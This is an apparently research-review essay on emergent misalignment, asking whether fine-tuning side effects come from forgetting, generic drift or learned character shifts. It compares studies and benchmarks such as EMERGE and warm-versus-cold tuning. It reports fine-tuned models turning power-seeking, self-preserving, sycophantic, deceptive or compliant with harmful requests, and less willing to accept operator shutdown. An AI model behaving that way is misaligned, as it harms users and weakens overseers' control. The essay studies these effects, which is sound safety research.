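- narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy, a taste for risk and claims of superintelligence;
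- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness and spitefulness at the opposite end;
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The agreement between models' groupings was at least 0.92, on a scale where 1 means that two groupings are identical, while shuffled data seldom exceeded 0.58. If persona selection is right, we would expect groups like these. However, the analysis pools fine-tuning with prompting, and the supervised runs alone supported only one or two groups.

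Some effects are easier to explain than others. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, which makes sense if the model has learned from fiction that conscious machines don't want to be switched off. Training virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, but it is harder to think of a character who has both traits.

These two figures are averages over three models, as is the 0.84 by which training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests. Working out how much of cooperation's effect is generic would require the drift of each model, because subtracting Qwen3.5-9B's drift from the three-model average would give a number that doesn't describe any of them.

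Training was very short, at about seven updates (fifty examples in batches of eight). The team went through the data three times for Nemotron because a single pass had no measurable effect. If forgetting builds up during training, a longer fine-tune could have a larger generic part. The team ran each combination only once, so the specific part can't be separated from the error for any single pair of traits. All the scores come from one judge, GPT-5.6-luna. A second judge ranked a sample of 1,200 answers similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but people made only spot checks.

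### Why drift is more than forgetting

Hunter and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B show how much depends on the choice of baseline.

| Trait | Drift | Neutral runs |
|---|---|---|
| Care for the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |

Suppose that a new fine-tune of this model, with the same number of examples and the same settings, lowers care for the user by 1.20 and raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.60 (both numbers are invented). If the neutral runs are used to estimate G, the specific parts are −1.20 + 0.34 = −0.86 and 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. If drift is used instead, they shrink to −0.21 and 0.04. The same experiment would count as a clear trait shift against the neutral runs, but as almost entirely generic against drift.

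The direction of the drift is one reason to identify it with forgetting. Across the 24 traits, the drift of Qwen3.5-9B correlates at 0.88 with the difference between its base model and itself, so the traits that post-training had changed most tended to move back furthest. Some of that could be a pull towards the middle of the scale, because a trait that starts near one end has more room to move towards the other. Controlling for the starting level lowers the correlation to 0.72, which is still high.

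Yet the neutral runs moved towards the base model much less clearly (0.43). Their shifts were small, so noise probably accounts for some of the difference. But the neutral datasets had the same form as the others, so something else about the trait-teaching data must have made drift on the traits in the table about three to five times as large as the neutral shift.

The fall in care for the user could come from the choice of traits. Hunter and colleagues class seven of the 24 as malevolent, including spitefulness, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. In Qwen3.5-9B, the supervised runs for all seven succeeded, while those for agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals, and honesty and humility failed and were dropped from the analysis, as was the run for neuroticism. The average over the remaining runs therefore leans towards unkind characters, and part of the fall is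 probably a trait shift that didn't cancel out in the average.

Another possibility is that answers with a strong character of any kind disturb the model more than neutral ones. They are less like what it would have written, so learning them may change it more and cause more forgetting. The reason would be different under the persona selection model, in which post-training made one character, the careful assistant, far more probable than the rest. Fifty answers with any pronounced trait are evidence against that character, so the model would give more weight to the wide range of characters it learned in pretraining. It would then resemble its base model more without having forgotten anything. Measuring how much each run changed the model would help decide between these explanations, but a correlation with the base model can't distinguish them.

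Some of the changes that fine-tunes share may also be newly learned. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on each of 24 traits and recorded how its internal activations shifted on neutral prompts. One shared direction made up roughly half the length of each shift. This model had no post-training, so the shared direction can't come from forgetting it. The direction may reflect the style of the answers or the habit of answering as an assistant.

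Even the neutral baseline data can move a model towards the traits of the model that wrote them. The team had GPT-4.1 mini, Nemotron-120B and Qwen3-8B answer questions without any special instructions, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's answers. The copy trained on Qwen3-8B's answers moved towards Qwen3-8B's traits (r = 0.90), and the copy trained on GPT-4.1 mini's answers moved towards GPT-4.1 mini's (r = 0.71). For Nemotron-120B, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

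### A model's own answers

One way to keep a model from picking up another author's character is to have it write its own training data. Besides repeating their runs with different seeds, Fraser and colleagues took 14,624 questions each from Dolly and Alpaca and replaced the published answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. They trained the model separately on the published and self-written answers, using the same settings, and then gave each trained version 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

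The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the published ones. When trained on its own answers to Dolly's questions, it became a little safer after the first pass, but after further passes it was slightly less safe than before training. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from new content or a new format in the answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA or the reduced numerical precision they used.

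That conclusion is sound, but the experiment can't distinguish forgetting from a trait shift. If answers y appear in the training data as often as the model itself would produce them, with probability p(y), the average gradient at the start of training is

Σ p(y) · ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Only chance differences between the sampled answers move the weights at first. The two versions therefore had the same number of updates but very different amounts of change, and forgetting predicts little damage where little changes. The persona account makes the same prediction. If p(y) already reflects the model's present beliefs about the Assistant's character, then

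Σ p(y) · P(h | y) = P(h)

so on average the model's own answers leave the probability of each character h where it was. (Both equations assume that the answers come from the model's full distribution. If the team had sampled only the likeliest answers, training would have made the model more set in its ways.)

The models may also have had no safety training to lose. Fraser and colleagues call them instruction-tuned, but link to downloads with the names of the base versions. If they used the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, the published answers may have made it more harmful by teaching it to follow instructions.

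### Warm and cold versions of the same conversations

Comparing two opposite styles avoids the problem that training a model on its own answers barely changes it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer tone without changing their factual content. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

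The team trained five models on the warm answers and asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 6.99 points.

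As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.

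Leaving aside error, the warm models change by G + T_warm and the cold models by G + T_cold. Subtracting one from the other removes G, so the difference must come from the style of the answers. This is good evidence that content matters, but it doesn't show that G is zero, because coldness is also a trait and may have its own effects. If fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy by four points and a direct style raised it by four, the cold model's accuracy would be unchanged. Training on the original, unrewritten answers would give a better estimate of G.

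The amount of warm and cold training wasn't quite equal in every model either. The open models had identical settings for both styles, but training GPT-4o on cold answers was unstable, so the team used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 for the cold answers and 0.25 for the warm ones. The comparison is cleaner in Qwen-32b and Llama-70b.

The link between warmth and error looks learned. When the team instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them, accuracy also fell, though by less and not as consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two sources of the link. People who want to be kind often soften the truth, so warmth and error may occur together in pretraining text. Or human raters in post-training may have rewarded warm answers over correct ones. Either would make this a correlated trait shift, but in the second case the association would come from post-training.

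How far the shift extends beyond the trained trait depends on how that trait is defined. The instructions for the warm rewriting included "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings, and validating feelings is close to agreeing with false beliefs. Wrong answers to plain quiz questions that contain no feelings or opinions are better evidence that an untrained trait changed. General knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge.

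### Harmful and correct advice

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on medical advice, varying only the share that was subtly harmful, from none to all. He then tested the models on behavior unrelated to medicine, such as whether they would turn down a chance to expand their own resources, accept being stopped by their operator and refuse harmful requests.

The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it did so far more than the correct advice. In Llama, the shift grew with the share of harmful advice. In Qwen, which can reason step by step before answering, nothing seemed to happen until 90% of the advice was harmful. But when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model, with the same weights, showed a shift that grew steadily with the share. A study that tested only the default setting would have concluded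 that the content hardly mattered. (Hunter and colleagues ran this model with reasoning switched off.)

Kaplan nevertheless views emergent misalignment as an erosion of existing alignment. His results rule out the simplest version of that view, in which equal amounts of training do equal damage, but not one in which harmful advice undoes safety training faster because it contradicts what that training taught. For a side effect to be a trait shift, it must therefore depend on the content of the training, but that dependence isn't enough to establish one.

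Other matched comparisons differ in how large the generic part is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the harmless controls barely changed misalignment scores, apart from one outlier. In the persona-collapse study, however, training on secure code produced most of the loss of consistency.

The generic change and the harmful change may differ only in degree. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how four models moved along seven internal directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In runs on four datasets, one of them harmless school mathematics, a single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved. This axis corresponds mostly to less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on mathematics problems moved the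 model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far.

Distance along the axis isn't a reliable sign of misalignment, though. Two Llama runs moved equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the one trained on subtly risky professional advice. Nghiem and colleagues could tell the two apart only by looking at all seven traits.

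### The same data with a different training objective

The formula treats the generic part as fixed for a given amount of training, but that part also depends on the training method. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives (the quantities that training tries to improve) on the same harmless material about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, models trained on the different objectives were about equally easy to jailbreak. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they differed, and those trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning were among the easiest to jailbreak.

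The six objectives weren't all trained on exactly the same data. Two of them learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe answers as the worse ones, which amounts to extra safety training. A third adds instructions to some of the prompts. The fairest comparison is between ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the same training with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, and its results are mixed. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the penalty as slowing the loss of safety, but on the mathematics data, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% without it, averaged over all amounts of training and all five kinds of jailbreak.

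The penalty had a clearer effect on character. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models increasingly endorsed statements typical of the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) as training went on, while models trained with the penalty showed no significant change. Since the training data were harmless, a study of harmful data would have to subtract the increase seen with ordinary fine-tuning before attributing the remaining change to a trait shift.

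## Whether ability and coherence fall with the trait

If forgetting causes a side effect, other abilities should usually suffer too, but a change of character can occur without such losses. Researchers can therefore compare the two explanations by testing knowledge, reasoning and coherence before and after fine-tuning that changes a trait.

In experiments so far, models have mostly kept their knowledge and reasoning but have often become less coherent. The loss of coherence is hard to interpret because it can also distort the measurement of the trait.

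### Confused answers that look malicious

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets. Two of these, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), train a model to answer with a single letter or word. Some of the fine-tuned models then answered harmful requests in the same way. Replying "B" to a request for help with a crime provides no help, yet Llama Guard 3, the classifier used as a judge, rated many such replies unsafe. In Qwen-3-4B, the rate of answers judged harmful rose as the text became less predictable to GPT-2, an old language model used to measure incoherence.

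These models had lost the ability to reply in sentences, a kind of forgetting that does not make a model dangerous. Someone who saw only the harm scores would have wrongly concluded that they had lost their refusals.

Studies of emergent misalignment try to avoid this mistake by using Betley and colleagues' coherence filter. The filter is lenient. Its cut-off is a score of 50, which the judge's instructions describe as an answer that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused". The separate prompt for scoring alignment begins by telling the judge that the questioner is worried the model might be harmful. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) criticises this wording as leading. A judge given this prompt may well mistake a muddled answer for a harmful one.

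To see how much the scoring matters, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. They collected 1,200 answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, then scored the same answers in several ways. The usual rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers under that rule and under one that also counts a score of exactly 30.

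| Judge and method | Below 30 | 30 or below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, the score it gives | 3.72 | 9.62 |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 mini, the score it gives | 8.02 | 12.87 |

The boundary matters because judges often give round numbers. For a model that other researchers had trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.87% without the boundary score and 42.00% with it, so about 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30. A weighted average avoids the problem. It uses the probability p(n) that the judge assigns to each possible score n:

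s = Σ n · p(n)

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.3 to a score of 20, 0.6 to 30 and 0.1 to 40, the most likely score is 30 but the average is 28. Averages rarely fall exactly on the boundary, and for the legal model, averaging gave 32.71% under either rule.

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations about taste produced a misalignment rate of 5.88%, compared with the 4.01% that Gupta and colleagues cite from another team's work on misaligned code. A difference of a few points between two papers may come from the scoring alone. The coherence filter had also removed 282 of the taste model's 1,200 answers, nearly a quarter. Gupta and colleagues say that their result doesn't distinguish eroded safeguards from lost ability or a new persona, and that studies of emergent misalignment have seldom tested a broad enough range of abilities to rule out forgetting.

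### Eight models and thirteen datasets

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items on eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, most of which contained bad advice or wrong answers in one field. Twelve of the datasets had a matched benign control. The scores exclude test items on the subject of the training data, so if a model was trained on bad legal advice, its answers to legal questions don't count.

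For each behaviour, the shift is the rise in the rate of misaligned answers as a share of the largest rise possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now misaligned. The formula magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so a rise of about 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425.

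The team measured ability by averaging scores on three tests that need no judge: ARC-Challenge for science questions, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. The table shows the average effect of the thirteen datasets on each model, with the last three columns in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Ability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
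| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Models can become misaligned without losing ability. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B became misaligned while their ability scores rose slightly. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability as Ministral-3-14B but showed less than half the misalignment. Ministral's result is harder to interpret because it changed most on both measures, and some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

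The dataset that Chen, Arditi and colleagues wrote to make models sycophantic is an even clearer example. It produced an average misalignment shift of 0.33 across the eight models, not counting sycophancy itself, while mathematics and instruction-following scores each rose by nearly two points. General damage can't easily explain why these models got worse on traits they weren't trained on but slightly better at mathematics.

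Lost knowledge could still inflate the scores for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, because the judge compares those answers with a reference answer. A model that no longer knows a fact may seem to be lying about it. To check for this, the team correlated lost ability with the shift in each behaviour across all the fine-tunes, and no correlation exceeded 0.27. The team also compared the average shifts, which were 0.261 after fine-tuning on the harmful data and −0.023 after fine-tuning on the matched controls, although the two sets of models differed by only 1.5 points in ability.

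Deception accounts for much of that gap, and it is one of the behaviours on which the judges agreed least with a human annotator. Without deception, the gap is still about 0.20. The ranking of the models hardly changed across fifteen combinations of cut-offs for scoring coherence and misalignment. However, each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the differences between models are less certain than the ranking suggests.

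The results for coherence are less favourable to the trait-shift explanation. Coherence fell in every model, by more than ten points in six of the eight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes this as a side effect of fine-tuning that doesn't consistently track misalignment. In the table, however, the loss of coherence and the misalignment shift have a rank correlation of about 0.69, which drops to about 0.26 without the two models that fine-tuning barely affected. Models that change tend to both lose coherence and become more misaligned, but among them, a larger loss of coherence doesn't reliably come with a larger misalignment shift.

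Refusals changed little and became slightly more common in all three Gemma models, but the models may still have become less safe. In Ministral, harmful answers rose by an average of 46 points across the four behaviours for which refusal counts as safe, which make up about half the benchmark. If each new harmful answer had replaced a refusal, refusals overall would have fallen by about 23 points, but they fell by 6.3. Many of the new answers therefore probably replaced other kinds of safe answer, such as disagreement with a hateful statement. A model that now agrees with such statements has changed its expressed opinions, which fits a trait shift better than a loss of refusals, though post-training may have taught the earlier opinions too.

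### A damaged ability to stay in character

Fine-tuning can also damage one ability and leave most others alone. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training wears down whatever a model uses to keep characters distinct and consistent. In the team's questionnaire experiment, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models rated 30 items about morality from 0 to 5, ten times in each of 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The measure of consistency is

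R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings, averaged over all roles and items.

A large part of the loss of consistency has nothing to do with harmful content, though the proportion depends on the scale. R falls by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so harmless training accounts for four fifths of the fall. These falls in R correspond to σ̄ becoming about four times as large after insecure code and two and a half times as large after secure code, so on that scale harmless training accounts for about half the added inconsistency (1.5 out of 3). The multiples are approximate because the percentages are averages over four models.

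The two kinds of training also made the answers unstable in different ways. After training on secure code, most of the ratings that varied did so by a single point. Training on insecure code produced larger differences. When GPT-4o rated the same item ten times in the same role, its ratings differed by four or five points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with two cases after secure code and none before training. Its ratings also became more extreme, with 73% at one end of the scale or the other after insecure code, compared with 48% after secure code and 19% before training.

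The models retained general knowledge much better. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss on a sample of 228 MMLU questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models scored about 2.3 points lower, so a small loss remains possible. To check whether GPT-4o had stopped following the answer format, the team gave it tables that matched letters with numbers and asked for the number beside a given letter. It got all 300 right, as it had before fine-tuning.

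Coherence scores don't identify this damage well. GPT-4o still scored 95.8 out of 100 for coherence on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues after fine-tuning on insecure code, although its ratings had become erratic. Qwen3-235B's coherence fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it fell further, to 45.6, when the model was fine-tuned on secure code instead. Its alignment score also fell after fine-tuning on secure code, from 93.1 to 82.1. That drop could reflect a real change in character or the judge's difficulty scoring incoherent text.

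Persona-model collapse therefore partly fits both explanations. A model learns to play a consistent character largely in pretraining, so losing that ability counts as forgetting, and harmless data cause much of the loss. But harmful content made the loss worse in every model tested. Bad advice on medicine, finance and sport also had a larger effect, reducing R by 38 to 47% in two Qwen models, compared with 26% for good medical advice.

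A model that had simply adopted a villain's character should answer as a villain would. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when told to play toxic characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, gave fairly high ratings to every moral concern, including those two. This is evidence against a simple switch to a villain's character, but it doesn't rule out a change of character alongside the damage.

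### Learning the task before the misalignment

The timing of a side effect can also show whether it comes with the new skill or separately. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure and secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment, and they measured emergent misalignment as the difference in scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model.

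Of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Three other models became misaligned in one of their two runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and compared how far the insecure-code skill and the change in alignment had progressed in each. At the last copy before a statistically significant difference in alignment appeared, the affected models had learned 93% of the skill on average, and never less than 75%. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93.3% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with almost no difference in alignment. The difference then grew sharply. Stopping training early is therefore a possible remedy.

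This order of events is hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment is an unavoidable result of learning the task. It is also hard to reconcile with the literal version of the persona selection model, in which a few insecure answers should make a malicious Assistant much more likely. By step 8, DeepSeek had been trained on about 1,000 of them. The order also doesn't fit easily with the claim that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one, because the model apparently wrote insecure code for a while without being broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues could reply that the model was only passing through this state on the way to the more stable general solution.

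However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the early copies were unchanged. In one completed run, a gap of 1.34 points between insecure and secure code was not significant, while in another a gap of 1.00 was. Small shifts in the early copies could also have gone undetected.

The title's explanation, too much training, is also incomplete, because the secure-code models trained for just as long as the insecure-code models. The training content must also have contributed to the difference between them. Schreiber and Goldstein still favour erosion of existing alignment as the explanation, partly because models that started out better aligned fell further (r = −0.60). They acknowledge that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A model with a high initial score also has more room to fall.

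The GPT-4o results show why a truthfulness test is a poor substitute for a test of ability. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model's misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence completions, and its performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, worsened by 19.5 points. The model may have forgotten the right answers, but it may also have become more willing to give wrong ones. The second explanation is plausible because its deception rose by 23.1 points.

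If the result depends on when training stops, comparing two models after an arbitrary number of steps can be misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first set a target for the ability they want to train, choose the training settings that achieve it and only then compare safety. They point out that two well-known methods for protecting safety, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, were tested with different trained layers, learning rates, numbers of passes, harmful questions and judges. Such results don't show which method loses less safety for the same gain in ability.

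In their own experiments, accuracy on the trained task generally kept rising over five passes through the data, while the rate of harmful answers usually rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen-3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average. A study that stopped after one pass would therefore have found a loss of safety in models that looked nearly unharmed when they were most accurate.

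If simple forgetting were the cause, more training should do more damage, so the recovery seems to count against it. But the models may only have become worse at writing harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues suspected of their own overfitted models. Accuracy on the trained task can't rule this out, because that is the only ability the training is sure to preserve. A capability goal makes comparisons fairer, but a test for forgetting must also measure abilities that the training data don't exercise.

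### When only the safety training is lost

A fine-tuned model that passes every test of knowledge and reasoning has not suffered general damage, but it may still have forgotten its safety training. In the worst case, chat models that Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples lost most of their refusals but little of their accuracy on science questions. Selective forgetting could produce this imbalance if refusals are learned from comparatively little data and depend on the first few tokens of a response.

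A loss of ability also fits both explanations. In the EMERGE experiments, training on bad legal advice lowered science scores by 10.6 points on average, and training on wrong mathematics lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points. These models may still be able to answer correctly. A person who gives bad legal advice on purpose might also give wrong science answers on purpose, and a similar trait shift in a model would look like lost knowledge.

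A more informative comparison is between refusal and another behaviour that post-training teaches, such as following instructions precisely. If fine-tuning were undoing post-training as a whole, instruction following should decline too. Across the thirteen EMERGE datasets, the average change in IFEval scores was only about −0.1 points and the largest fall was 3.6, so these models did not simply revert towards their base models.

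Comparing refusal with instruction following isn't quite a fair test of the forgetting explanation. Nearly every fine-tuning example pairs a request with a direct answer, so the training rehearses instruction following but not refusal. A better comparison would use a morally neutral habit that post-training teaches and the new examples never show, such as asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. If that habit disappeared along with the refusals, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

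## Whether the earlier behaviour was erased, hidden or never there

If fine-tuning makes a model malicious and that model was never trained to refuse harmful requests, forgetting such training can't be the reason. For a model that did have this training, it helps to know how fast the old behaviour returns, because a model that relearns it from only a few examples has probably kept most of what supported it.

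### A model that nobody taught to refuse

OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal evaluations. To make it, the company left safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned both this version and the ordinary GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. A grader then checked the models' replies to 44 other prompts for malice towards humans and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

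Before it was fine-tuned on wrong answers, the helpful-only model already gave misaligned replies 7% of the time. About half of those replies recommended suicide to someone asking about an ordinary problem in their life, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. After the fine-tuning, the model was misaligned on a wide range of prompts, about as often as the safety-trained GPT-4o was after the same training.

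Losing refusals is therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment. But the helpful-only model had still been post-trained, and it could have lost other things it learned then, such as a habit of giving accurate advice. A base model would be a stricter test because it has no assistant training to lose. The helpful-only model also differed from GPT-4o in more than its lack of refusals. OpenAI's researchers suspect that training it to comply with requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions had changed its other behaviour too, which would itself be a trait shift.

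Fine-tuning this model on ordinary, harmless human-written data had a different effect. Its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level, but nearly all the bad replies were of the same few types as before. This can't be a loss of refusals, since the model had none. Perhaps the fine-tuning weakened something else that had kept those replies fairly rare. The researchers note that this resembles the damage Qi and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning, but they did not investigate further.

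Reinforcement learning gave another result that forgetting doesn't predict. When a grader rewarded wrong answers, a helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. If misalignment came from losing safety training, the safety-trained model should have had further to fall. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own answers. A model that already gives a malicious answer now and then has more for such a grader to reward. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some kinds of request.)

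### Refusals that return after ten examples

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, doubted that a handful of examples could erase safety training that typically uses more than 100,000. They repeated the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and after ten passes over the ten conversations, the model's safety score on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the altered model for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals from the original model, and the score rose to about 99%.

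Some researchers call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the knowledge remains and a little training can restore performance. They argue that performance depends on both underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task at hand, and that only task alignment is lost. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that a single safety example fully restored safety in five models, however many harmful examples had been used in fine-tuning.

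Quick relearning is evidence of survival only if a model that never had the behaviour would learn it more slowly. Psychologists who study memory call the difference "savings", and one can write it as

savings = 1 − n_again / n_first

where n_again is the number of examples the altered model needs to reach a given score, and n_first is the number a comparable model needs if it never had the behaviour. Savings near 1 mean that nearly everything survived, and savings near 0 mean that nothing useful did.

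For refusals, Zheng and colleagues measured only how many examples it takes to restore the behaviour, not how many it takes to teach it for the first time (n_first). That second number may also be small. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that even a base model seldom gives a harmful answer once its reply opens with an apology, so ten examples may be enough to teach refusal from scratch. If a model with no safety training needed, say, 15 examples, the savings would be only a third. The helpful-only GPT-4o would be a good model for measuring n_first, which connects whether there was any refusal behaviour to lose with how quickly it returns.

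The same caution applies to one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that a fixed refusal-style opening reduced attack success by 50% with no change to the weights, and they infer that the model's representations of danger are intact. But a model without safety training also responds to such an opening. Their stronger evidence comes from copying internal activations between the safe model and its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer begins. They found that the final layer largely controls whether the model refuses or complies.

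### Facts that survive a collapse

For facts, Zheng and colleagues included the comparison that is missing for refusals. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 others. In the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

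To see what had survived, the team took copies of the model from throughout training, trained each for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The training half contains none of the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored near zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final model. Almost all the facts had survived, although the model had stopped producing them when asked.

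The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question-answering training had, which suggests that they mainly undid the old task alignment. Later steps changed the weights along very different directions, particularly in the lower layers, including the embedding layer, which turns text into numbers. Freezing those layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new facts almost perfectly. Elastic weight consolidation reached only about 13% when the model had learned the new facts equally well, because its importance scores did not single out the lower layers. Replaying a fifth of the old questions raised accuracy to 77%.

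Freezing the six lowest layers during the obedient-agent training also reduced the success rate of harmful requests afterwards, from 99.80% to 1.15%. This fits the idea that training had disrupted access to refusal, but the frozen model may instead have failed to take on the obedient character. Zheng and colleagues do not offer freezing as a defence against attacks. It is unclear how their emphasis on the lowest layers fits with Guo and colleagues' results, which point to the highest. Disruption could start in the lowest layers and take effect near the output, but the two teams studied different kinds of fine-tuning.

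### What hides a memory

Language models can lose an ability without losing the knowledge that supports it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported in 2024 that a different prompt could restore a lost capability. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues investigated what hides the knowledge and when further training on new material brings it back.

They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they gave each group half of the possible answers, so that, for example, people in A came from one set of towns and people in B from another. Then they fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing about A, and then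 slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the sudden collapse.

To explain this, the team split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact *a* into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a(t) is the list of scores for all possible answers after *t* steps of fine-tuning, c(t) is the average change over all old facts about the same attribute, and v_a(t) is the remainder, specific to the individual fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

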